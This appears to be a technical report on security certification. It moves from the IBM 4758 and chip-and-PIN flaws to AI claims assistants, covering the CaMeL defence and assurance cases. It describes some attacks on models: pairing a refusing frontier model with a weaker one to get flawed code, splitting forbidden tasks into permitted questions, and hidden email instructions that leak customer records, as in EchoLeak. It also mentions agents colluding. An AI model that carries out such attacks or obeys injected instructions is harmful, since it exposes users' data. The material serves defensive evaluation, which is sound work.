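The IBM 4758 was a card that fitted inside a PC and cost about $4,000, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001). Banks used it to store secret keys and encrypt data with them, so that the keys never had to leave the card in readable form. The Cambridge researchers note that it was the first device of its kind to pass FIPS 140-1 at level 4. To protect against anyone trying to open it, the card had several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard epoxy, and sensors for temperature and X-rays.

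The validation covered the hardware and firmware at level 4 and the operating system at level 3. It did not cover the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software a bank used to send commands to the card, although IBM supplied the CCA free with the card. IBM had designed the CCA so that no single employee could obtain the bank's most sensitive keys.

Those keys were for triple-DES, an encryption method whose 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves. It encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right, and encrypts with the left again. If the halves are identical, the first two steps cancel out, which leaves single-DES, an older method with a 56-bit key. This let the card work with older systems, but by 2001 a computer could find a single-DES key by trying every possibility. The CCA therefore allowed users to export a triple-DES key only if they encrypted it with another triple-DES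 key.

Two Cambridge researchers, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, got around this rule. Murdoch and colleagues explain that an attacker could have the card generate two 56-bit keys. The attacker could then find both by brute force, which took two days in 2001. The CCA did not bind the halves of a key together, so the attacker could join the two known keys into one triple-DES key. The card would then encrypt other triple-DES keys under it for export, and the attacker could decrypt them all.

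Trying every 112-bit key takes up to 2^112 attempts, but trying every 56-bit key twice takes only 2^57. Some of the stolen keys would have let a thief calculate customers' PINs from their account numbers, and one such key covered tens of thousands of accounts.

Each decision that led to this failure was defensible. The evaluators had judged the card's resistance to tampering, and the attack involved no tampering. The University of Cambridge researchers accept that they did not break the validation. Limiting the validation to the hardware and operating system made sense because customers could run other software on the card, and cards without the CCA were not vulnerable. The CCA's designers had reason to support older systems, and their export rule was a sensible precaution. The banks bought the highest-rated product available, but they needed protection against a dishonest employee. That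 protection depended on the CCA, which nobody had evaluated.

Perhaps three or four people in a bank had the access needed for the attack. This made an attack less likely, but they were the people the CCA was supposed to restrain.

Evaluating the CCA might not have exposed the flaw either. The attack used permitted commands in an unexpected combination, so an evaluator who tested them one at a time could have passed them all. IBM later added more commands. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) showed that two of them exposed secret keys and PINs, even though the hardware was as hard to open as before.

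### Chip and PIN

The IBM 4758 had an uncertified part that a careful buyer could have asked about. The flaw in chip-and-PIN payments was harder to locate because it lay in how the parts interacted. By early 2008, more than 730 million cards used EMV (Europay, MasterCard and Visa), the standard for these payments.

When a customer types her PIN into a shop's terminal, the terminal sends it to the card, which replies whether it is correct. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that the terminal had no way to check that this reply was genuine. The researchers placed a device between a card and the terminal. When the terminal sent a PIN, the device answered that it was correct without passing it to the card, so any PIN would work. The terminal recorded a successful PIN check, while the card recorded that none had taken place, as happens when a customer signs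 instead.

The bank that issued the card received reports from both the terminal and the card. The terminal's report recorded no failures, but it did not identify which method of verifying the cardholder had succeeded. The card's report often showed whether the card had checked a PIN, but in the bank's own format, which the terminal could not read. The bank could read it but did not know whether the terminal had asked for a PIN or a signature. Each report alone was consistent with an honest purchase. Detecting the contradiction required comparing what the card and the terminal had each recorded about the PIN.

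The attack worked with several cards on live terminals at three sites, using cheap parts that anyone could buy. It did not work at cash machines, where the bank checks the PIN itself.

A bank could follow the specification in full and still be vulnerable. The core EMV documents were 707 pages long, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and no single section was enough to understand the security of a payment. To confirm the flaw, Murdoch and colleagues had to establish 14 facts, most of them scattered over several volumes. Three were in no document, and the researchers found them by experiment. Ross Anderson, quoted in Schneier's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN* (2010), complained that none of the specifications listed the checks a bank's own computers needed to make. Hundreds of banks therefore got them wrong independently, and were falsely reassured because they had followed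 the common rules.

In 1999, two researchers studying EMV for internet payments had already noticed that the PIN check was unauthenticated, but they did not consider a device in a shop that could alter the messages. In Britain, a separate standard required terminals to send the two pieces of information a bank needed to detect the attack, but the banks were evidently not comparing them, possibly because the data got lost or corrupted on the way.

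A bank could try to fix the problem by issuing new cards that requested the terminal's record of the method used, but that would take years. Changing the shared standard required agreement among banks, shops, equipment makers and card schemes, and of the banks, only those that issued cards had much incentive to act. The receipt from a fraudulent purchase still read "Verified by PIN", and in a 2009 dispute, the bank and an adjudicator relied on those words to hold the customer liable.

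Some critics of the research replied that chip cards had still reduced fraud with lost and stolen cards. This is a reasonable argument for chip cards over signatures, but it does not support the banks' claim to customers that nobody could use a card without the correct PIN.

### Which security properties survive

Despite these failures, researchers have identified conditions under which a system keeps the security properties of its parts, so certifying the parts separately can sometimes work.

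Daryl McCullough showed that some confidentiality properties can fail when systems are connected. In rough outline, his counterexample has two programs that process confidential jobs, and outsiders can ask each one whether it is idle. A program may answer "idle" only if it has finished every job it has received, and sometimes it gives no answer even then. An outsider therefore can't tell from the answer whether there have been any confidential jobs, because the program may have received none or finished them all.

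Now suppose each program passes its finished jobs to the other. A job that enters this loop never leaves it, so from then on at least one program always has work. If both return "idle" to the same query, the outsider knows that no confidential job has entered the loop. She could not have learned this from either program alone.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, identifies feedback as the cause of the insecurity. He also considers two programs so fast that counting the answers of either one alone reveals nothing, because each answers "idle" half the time whether or not there is a job in the loop. When the loop is empty, both answer "idle" to a quarter of queries, but when it contains a job, they never both do. An outsider who sends ten queries and never gets "idle" from both can be fairly confident that the loop contains a job, since an empty loop would produce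 that result only about 6% of the time.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove that non-interference, a kind of confidentiality, is preserved when parts are connected so that no output returns to an earlier part. They give a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Certifiers can also require a stronger property. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes restrictiveness, which a system has if all its parts have it.

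The claims assistant has a lot of feedback. Its replies help a fraudster write his next email, and the records it finds influence what it does next. A certifier therefore cannot rely on the results for systems without feedback, although the feedback does not prove that the assistant leaks information.

One-way connections can also make a system insecure when each part is rated only for a limited task. Suppose one computer holds top secret and secret files, another holds secret and confidential files, and each is secure enough to keep its own two levels apart. If a network connects them, an attacker who defeats both can move a top secret file down to the confidential level, a larger gap than either computer was rated to protect.

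Cryptographers have studied a similar problem with protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, explains that early definitions of security covered a single run of a protocol. Some protocols that meet such a definition fail when an attacker coordinates just two simultaneous runs.

In a relay attack on chip cards, a customer inserts a card into a tampered terminal to pay for a meal. The terminal relays messages between that card and a fake card that an accomplice is using to buy diamonds. The customer's card and the jeweller's terminal both follow the protocol correctly, but the customer is charged for the diamonds.

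Canetti compares a protocol with an ideal process in which a trusted party receives everyone's inputs, does the calculation and returns the results. To be secure, the real protocol must not let an attacker do any damage that would be impossible in the ideal process. He tests this with an outside program that represents everything else on the network and can exchange information with the attacker at any time. If no such program can distinguish the real protocol from the ideal process, the protocol remains secure alongside any number of others.

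A laboratory could certify such a protocol in isolation, but only after someone has defined the ideal process exactly. People can do this for a protocol for agreeing on a secret key. For the claims assistant, they would need an exact rule for deciding which claims are honest, and an insurer that had such a rule would have little need for a language model.

### Rushby's conditions for aircraft software

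Aircraft engineers also have to consider what happens when a part fails. When Rushby wrote *Modular Certification* (2001), regulators certified each aircraft as a whole and had no established way to certify software components separately. He uses Concorde's tyres to explain why separate certification is difficult. Engineers could list the tyres' normal interactions with the aircraft, such as weight and heat, but a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. The same tyre might pose no such danger on another aircraft.

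Rushby concludes that certifying parts separately is not feasible in general, but may be feasible for software components that share an aircraft's computers. The shared system must isolate the components, so that a faulty one can affect the others only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly. Something outside the components has to enforce this isolation, because a faulty component might break it.

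Each component also needs a statement of what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, both in normal operation and when something fails. For example, the software for the thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, may use data from the engine controller. The certifier must check that the software still does something safe if the data is wrong or stops arriving, and that one failure does not set off a series of worse ones.

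Security failures can be deliberate, so Rushby's *Compositional Certification* requires that components affect one another only through the connections the certifier knows about, even if an untrusted component is malicious.

These results suggest three conditions for relying on separate certificates. The parts must have no hidden connections, and the required security property must survive the way they are connected. Where one part depends on another's behaviour, that behaviour must be guaranteed even under attack. The attackers did not get through the IBM 4758's casing, so it did well on the first condition. But the bank assumed that the CCA would never let one employee extract the keys, and no certificate guaranteed that. With chip and PIN, banks relied on the card and the terminal to agree about the PIN check, but no part of the system ensured that they did.

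### Combinations of safe AI models

In these cases, a manufacturer or an industry put the parts together, but an attacker can combine AI models himself. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested pairs of a frontier model and a weaker one. The frontier models, among the most capable at the time, could write difficult programs but refused harmful requests, while the weaker models usually answered such requests but often wrote programs that did not work.

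The attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw, perhaps to slip into software that other people use. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming tasks and suggest three flaws for each, giving 300 test cases. The attacker first asked Claude 3 Opus for a secure program without mentioning the flaw, then asked a weaker model to add it. Claude 3 Opus alone never produced a flawed program. The table shows how often each weaker model succeeded alone, in its better attempt, and with Claude 3 Opus.

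| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Dividing the task into two steps does not explain the improvement. Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3% of the time when it did both steps itself, and the two Mistral models did worse in two steps than in one. But the benefit of combining models varied widely, and Mistral 7B was hardly safe on its own, since it succeeded in almost a quarter of cases.

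GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because expert review of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Its mistakes could have changed the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

An attacker who cannot see how to divide a task can have the weaker model suggest related but harmless tasks. The frontier model solves these, and the weaker model uses the solutions as examples. Combinations of models produced hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images much more often than single models did.

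The frontier model passed its safety test because it refused, while most of the weaker models passed because they were not capable enough. The two kinds of pass look the same in a list of failed attacks, but a lack of ability stops protecting anyone once the attacker can get help from a more capable model. A certificate should therefore record why the attacks failed as well as how many did.

More tests of the frontier model's refusals would not have revealed the problem, because the model never produced anything harmful. To prevent this misuse, it would have had to refuse requests for secure programs, which honest programmers need. It is also unclear how much the frontier model added to what was already available, because Jones and colleagues compared the pairs with single models, not with an attacker who copies a secure program from the internet.

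They recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, since any new model could create a new risk. Another company's release could therefore make a model's certificate misleading. Testing every pair of the 22 models in the 2025 competition on AI agents would take 231 trials, and an attacker could also combine three models.

### Permitted answers and groups of agents

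Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that an attacker can divide some forbidden tasks into permitted ones, which a single filtered model will carry out one at a time.

For example, a fraudster with a list of the insurer's million customers might want to identify which one made a particular claim. He could ask the claims assistant whether the claimant is over 40, whether she drives a diesel car, and so on. If each answer halves the number of possible customers, 20 answers are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A filter that checked each reply separately might approve them all. The insurer would need to limit the total information the assistant reveals about a claim, and the laboratory would have to test that limit with long series of questions.

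Systems of several AI agents could also have connections their designers did not intend. Jones and colleagues cite speculation that new risks could emerge when agents interact, and some initial evidence that agents can collude. A certifier should test whether the agents are isolated, as Rushby's conditions require, before relying on separate tests of each agent.

### Three approved functions and a data leak

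The claims assistant can read outside emails, open policy records and send messages. Suppose three teams at the insurer each review one of these functions.

| Function | Why the team approves it | What the team assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside emails | Reading an email does not change or reveal any records | The assistant will not follow instructions in an email |
| Opening policy records | Only the insurer's own software has access | Every request comes from someone entitled to the record |
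| Sending messages | The insurer writes to customers every day | The messages contain no other customer's information |

Each approval is reasonable if its assumption holds, but none of the teams checks whether another part of the system makes that assumption true. A fraudster can send an email with hidden instructions to find another customer's record and include it in the reply. If the assistant obeys, it uses its three approved functions to read the instructions, open the record and send it to the fraudster.

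EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, had the same general form. Copilot could answer employees' questions using their emails and their company's documents. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot might read later while answering an employee's question. Copilot could then put confidential information in a web address that the employee's software opened automatically, sending it to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The case is evidence that a widely used product had such a weakness, but not that criminals exploited it.

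Removing any one of the assistant's three functions would prevent this leak. Restricting a function can also work, but some restrictions are too loose. If the assistant can write only to customers' registered addresses, a fraudster with his own policy can still receive another customer's record. The insurer needs a stricter rule that information from a policy goes only to the address on that policy. It should enforce this rule with ordinary code outside the model, which is also how other designs separate untrusted input from actions.

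Checking every combination of functions soon becomes impractical. An assistant with ten functions has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. Reviewers can reduce the work by identifying which functions accept outside text, which can reach confidential data and which can send information out. They can then concentrate on combinations that can do all three. They should repeat this review whenever the supplier adds a function, since adding two commands to the IBM 4758 made new attacks possible.

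### One model under many certificates

A weakness can also spread because many products share a part. Suppose each of a dozen insurers has an assistant with a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that its laboratory missed. If the flaws are independent, the probability that at least three assistants are flawed is about 2%, and the probability that all twelve are is practically zero. But if the assistants use the same model, and any flaw would be in that model, there is a 5% chance that all twelve are flawed. Each insurer's own risk is 5% in both cases, so a certificate covering only one insurer would not show the difference.

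Buying different models may help less than the insurers expect. The 2025 competition on AI agents showed that strong attacks on one model often work on others. The organisers chose these attacks for their strength, so a typical attack would probably work on fewer models, but a fraudster can also choose the strongest attacks he finds. The insurers' own restrictions still matter, because an attack that makes the model follow a fraudster's instructions will not produce a payment if the assistant has no access to the payment system.

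Shared documents can have a similar effect. The banks that used EMV ran their own systems, but they worked from the same specifications and made the same mistake about PIN checks.

Sharing a model also has benefits. Researchers are more likely to study a popular model, and its maker can repair it for all twelve insurers at once. A dozen obscure models might each have more flaws, so a regulator who wants insurers to use different models should check that the alternatives are good enough.

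References between certificates make shared parts easier to trace. The evaluation of a smart card, for example, can rely on an earlier certificate for its chip. Janovsky and colleagues' tool used such references to find more certificates that the ROCA flaw might affect. A reference does not always mean that one product depends on another, so the products found this way still needed to be checked for the flaw.

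A gap can also go unnoticed when one certificate refers to another. Suppose the model's certificate assumes that the assistant's supplier will filter out hostile emails, while the assistant's certificate cites the model's as evidence that the model can handle them. Each certificate then depends on protection that the other does not provide. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning can be unsound, though logicians have proved some forms of it valid. A certificate that refers to another should therefore list the other's assumptions and identify who ensures that they hold.

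### The cost of assessing the whole system

A laboratory could avoid many of these gaps by testing the whole assistant at every insurer, but this would be expensive. Suppose a full assessment costs €200,000. Twelve insurers would then pay €2.4 million. If the laboratory could instead test the model once for €150,000 and each insurer's connections to it for €30,000, the total would be €510,000. If the model had four new versions a year and the tests were repeated for each, the yearly cost would be €9.6 million for full assessments and about €2 million for the shared approach.

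Rushby saw similar benefits for aviation, where certification is a significant part of the cost. A supplier could prepare most of the evidence for a component once and use it for several aircraft. But this is worthwhile only if checking how the component fits into each aircraft costs less than assessing everything together and is at least as safe. In the insurance example, the €30,000 has to pay for real attacks through the mailbox, the records and the payment system. If it pays only for a check that the model has a valid certificate, the insurers will be in the same position as the banks that bought the IBM 4758.

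Giving up reusable certificates could also make the assessments worse, because laboratories would spend much of their time repeating the same tests on the same model. Reusing the model's test results leaves them more time to examine each insurer's own arrangements, which the Ware Report assigned to installation certification. Small suppliers might be unable to afford certification if the model's tests had to be repeated.

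A certifier can reuse more evidence for some parts than for others. A certificate for the module that encrypts stored records can remain useful in many systems, provided it covers the module's commands as well as its casing. The model, its instructions and filters, and its access to emails, records and payments need to be tested together, because a fraudster's email can affect them all. That means testing more than the model alone, but much less than the insurer's entire computer system.

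Even a full assessment of the claims assistant would not cover the combinations that Jones and colleagues studied, because the attacker assembles them. Neither model's maker controls the combination or can submit it for certification. A public body, or the makers working together, would have to test such combinations, and each model's certificate could list the other models the laboratory tested it with.

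## Proofs, design constraints and assurance cases

A certifier who wants to rely less on failed attacks as evidence can ask for a mathematical proof about the model, a design that limits the damage if someone fools it, or records of how the supplier built the model. Each kind of evidence depends on assumptions. An assurance case sets out those assumptions next to the test results so a reader can judge which ones matter most.

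### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a proof that changing an input by up to a set amount will not alter a model's output. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so it is one of the proofs of sufficiency that Herley's argument does not apply to.

Some methods calculate the guarantee directly. For an image classifier, they take the range of values each pixel could have after a permitted change and calculate the range of possible results layer by layer. If the original category still scores highest in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that these methods restrict how developers design and train the model, and take too much time and memory for complex models.

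Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. Suppose the claims assistant uses such a classifier to decide whether a photograph shows a dented car. A program makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and runs the classifier on them all. The most common answer becomes the answer for the photograph. If an attacker makes a small change to the photograph, every noisy copy changes by the same small amount. When the noise is large compared with that change, the new copies closely resemble the old ones, and the share of copies that receive each answer can change only a little.

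The answer cannot change within a radius of

*r* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's probability, and *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If an attacker moves the photograph a distance of 1, the winner's share of the vote can fall from 99% to 63% at worst, and at a distance of 1.16 it can fall to a tie.

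To measure this distance, the program squares the change in every colour value, adds the squares and takes the square root. If values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 0.003 to every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a distance of 1.73.

Certifying a larger radius can take many more noisy copies. If 299 copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.99, by the same formula that applies to a run of failed attacks. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises only to about 2.0. Stronger noise can also increase the radius, but it makes the classifier less accurate. If doubling the noise to 1.0 cut the most common answer's share to 85% and gave the second most common answer the other 15%, the radius would shrink to 1.04.

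### What a certified radius leaves out

The proof guarantees that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. Cullen and colleagues stress that an altered image can also have a certified radius. If a fraudster has already changed his photograph enough to fool the classifier, the proof may only guarantee that small further changes will not correct the mistake. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned nothing and favours the same answer with 75% probability whatever it is shown. With noise of 0.5, every photograph would have a certified radius of about 0.34.

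The guarantee also depends on how the program measures distance. Rotating a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels, so the result may lie far outside the radius even though it looks almost the same to a person. Radii are often too small to cover every invisible change, and they provide no protection against backdoors or theft of the model. An attacker who can see the radius also learns how large a change must be before the guarantee stops applying, so Cullen and colleagues would show it only to people with trusted access.

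They worry most that buyers will take "certified" to mean "secure" and neglect other protections. They acknowledge the counterargument that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but think such guarantees are likely to produce "security theatre".

This is a good objection to treating one photograph's radius as evidence that the photograph is genuine, but a laboratory can instead apply the method to a set of honest photographs with known answers. Suppose the classifier is correct, with a radius of at least 1, on 700 out of 1,000. Apart from the small sampling error in each calculation, no attack within that distance could push its accuracy on these photographs below 70%, a minimum that an attack trial cannot establish. The proof does not cover a fraudster who sends an unaltered photograph of somebody else's dented car.

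### How far the proofs reach for language models

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, applies a similar idea to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives SmoothLLM's guarantee as a sum of binomial probabilities. If each of ten altered copies has a 70% chance of defeating the jailbreak, the chance that at least half do so is 95%. If each has only a 30% chance, it falls to 15%. Voting therefore strengthens the defence against jailbreaks that usually fail when a few characters change, but weakens it against those that usually survive.

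The proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. The paper instead allows a small probability that the jailbreak still succeeds, estimated from experiments with known attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends partly on attack trials again.

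*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) measures the radius in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its filter checks random selections of a prompt's tokens, some of which will contain none of the attacker's changes. If an attacker changes five tokens out of 100, a random selection of 20 contains none of the changed tokens 32% of the time, and a selection of five contains none 77% of the time. Smaller selections give a stronger guarantee but leave the filter less text to check.

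Models that read both images and text can use ordinary randomised smoothing for the images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the method usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input, and studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours of computing, although many machines could share the work.

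All these proofs assume that the attacker alters an original input and can change it only within a set limit. A fraudster who emails the claims assistant writes the whole message himself, so there is no honest original. Certified robustness has therefore so far offered little protection against prompt injection.

### CaMeL

A supplier can instead assume that someone will fool the model, and restrict what the model can do afterwards. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A certifier can then examine the ordinary code around the model, which is much easier to analyse than the model itself.

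The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's, in which one language model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. In the claims assistant, it could work like this:

1. The planning model reads the insurer's instructions, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program to extract the claim number, open the record and send the customer a reply.
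2. The second model reads the email and returns the claim number. It has no access to records, payments or outgoing messages.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the insurer's rules, such as a rule that information from a policy may go only to the address on that policy.

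If the email contains a hidden instruction to send another customer's record, the second model may be fooled, but it cannot send anything. It could still return the other customer's claim number. The program would then open the wrong record, but the label check would stop the program from sending it.

CaMeL does not check whether an email is truthful. If the program pays every invoice that the second model classifies as genuine, a fraudster only has to make his invoice convincing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker only chooses among actions that the program already allows. The insurer would still need a payment limit and a way of detecting false invoices.

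### CaMeL in tests

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the public set of tasks for AI agents, while an undefended system completed 84%. Later tests found larger reductions in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's data rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Both papers propose competing designs, and results also depend on the underlying model, so the insurer should measure the reduction on its own claims.

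CaMeL also requires more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one evaluation in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

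The design's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to also email the information to an outsider. The first agent retrieved the data safely, and the second put a summary of it into a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

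Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter stops a program from mixing the two. The tests used five language models, with 949 attacks on each.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The last two rates are too close for the attack counts alone to be a strong reason to prefer multi-CaMeL. A better reason is that every successful attack on the separately protected agents used the gap between agents that multi-CaMeL closes. Peters-Gill and colleagues also caution that the attacks may have been too weak, because GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. In a separate test of ordinary work, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models,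 the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

### Successors with stronger proofs

CaMeL's data tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the unchanged variable counts as public, and the program can send an email that reveals the balance. CaMeL also lets a program retry after the interpreter blocks it. Whether the interpreter blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

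Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for AI agents in which every value carries a label. They proved, using software to check each step, that secret data cannot influence public results, apart from explicitly stated exceptions such as information revealed by whether a program finishes. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks illustrate that a proof about information flow does not show that the agent's rules forbid every harmful action.

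*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks the planning model's program before it runs. The tool converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps and searches every path for a rule violation. For the insurer, the rule might be that no payment happens before a clerk approves it. If the tool finds a path that skips the approval, it sends the path back to the planning model, which can then correct the program. The diagram simplifies loops, so the tool may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the amount of an invoice, still need a check while the program runs.

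Testers can also check such restrictions without finding a working jailbreak. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, using 609 combinations of tasks and attacks. A laboratory could test the claims assistant's payment limit in the same way, by inserting a request for €10,000 and checking that the code blocks it. The result would not depend on the testers' skill at writing deceptive emails, although the code could still have a flaw that none of the inserted actions triggered.

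### Evidence about how the supplier built the system

Process evidence comes from audits of training data, development methods and changes to the product. It is especially useful against backdoors, which tests of the finished model are likely to miss. A laboratory can check who had access to the training data and whether anyone altered it.

Anisetti and colleagues tested their proposal for separate assessments on a malware detector. The training data passed because a search found no poisoned samples. The training process failed because the developers had used neither randomised smoothing nor training on deliberately altered samples. The finished detector missed every disguised sample the testers sent, which the failed process check helped to explain. A certificate for the training data alone would have been accurate, but a buyer could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the detector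 worked.

Studies of AI certification catalogues show that audits based on them can be far from a security test. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) attempted a trial certification of the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, a film installation that changes its story according to the viewer's facial expression. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, which covers six areas of risk. They examined only reliability and fairness, and the software passed neither. It needed better documentation and robustness tests for reliability, and much more work for fairness.

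The catalogue's first step is to rate how serious each area is. Autischer and colleagues rated safety and security as low risk because a malfunction would not injure anyone or cause a large financial loss, and they did not examine that area further. The catalogue's questions all concern documents rather than code, and some are nearly identical. The published documents did not identify the trained model in the installation, so the assessors had to assume which one it was. The original developers had moved on to other work, but a supplier with an active team could have filled such gaps.

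Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, also find the catalogue cumbersome. It is more than 100 pages long, and a developer has to consult all six areas to check all the measures concerning data. They propose four shorter documents that follow the stages of development. This would probably make records easier to keep, but it would not replace testing the product by attacking it.

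Work on certifying machine learning for transport may not fill the gap. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) drew on specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, but it explicitly excludes cybersecurity.

Process evidence cannot guarantee a secure product, because even a careful developer can produce an insecure one. Common Criteria evaluations examine development procedures as well as products, and they still missed the EUCLEAK flaw. But audits can find weaknesses that testing misses. For example, an audit might find that the supplier of the claims assistant lets any employee change the filters without review, which testing with thousands of fraudulent invoices might never reveal.

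### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "a customer's record goes only to the address on that customer's policy". The evidence might be a test report or a proof about the code that sends messages. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. The claim could still be false even if the evidence is accurate, for example because the assistant has another way to send messages. *Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for more rigorous cases, calls such reasons for doubt "defeaters" and proposes that developers record each one and either answer it or justify accepting it.

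Doubts accumulate when a conclusion depends on several claims. If a certifier is 95% confident in each of six claims, her confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%. A long assurance case with strong evidence at every step can therefore justify only modest confidence in its conclusion.

Security-informed safety uses the same structure to cover safety and security together. Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud summarised the idea in the subtitle of a 2013 paper, "If it's not secure, it's not safe". For each hazard in a safety case, the analyst considers deliberate attack as a possible cause. For the claims assistant, the hazard might be a payment to the wrong person. The model could misread an account number, or a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice.

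An attack can also invalidate calculations that were sound for accidents. Suppose the filter and a second check each miss one wrong payment in 1,000. If they fail independently, only one wrong payment in a million gets past both. But a fraudster will look for an invoice that defeats both checks, and if he finds one, the calculation no longer applies. The analyst must also consider tampering by suppliers and attackers who become more capable while the product stays the same.

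*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm. The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. A mathematical model then combines this effort with estimates of how many people might attempt misuse and how persistent they would be, to estimate the risk. The developer repeats the calculation after release so it can respond if a new jailbreak raises the risk above an agreed limit.

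An assurance case like this makes better use of failed attacks than counting them does, because it links the red team's effort to the expected harm. But some of the other inputs are very uncertain. Nobody has good figures for how many people would try to use an AI system to cause a disaster, and the result could change greatly with that estimate. An insurer has an easier task because it has records of past fraud.

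### A case for the claims assistant

Suppose the supplier claims that fraudsters can obtain at most €4,000 in false automatic payments before the insurer stops them, and that the assistant never sends a customer's record to anyone else. The code limits total automatic payments to €2,000 a day, and clerks review each payment within two days.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Role of negative tests |
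|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments never exceed €2,000 a day | Proof about the payment code | The assistant may have another route to the payment system | Small: testers search for other routes |
| Clerks notice false payments within two days | A trial in which testers plant false payments | Real frauds may be more convincing | None: the clerks pass by finding something |
| Records go only to the address on the policy | Code that tracks and restricts information | The tracking may miss a leak | Moderate: testers simulate a compromised model |
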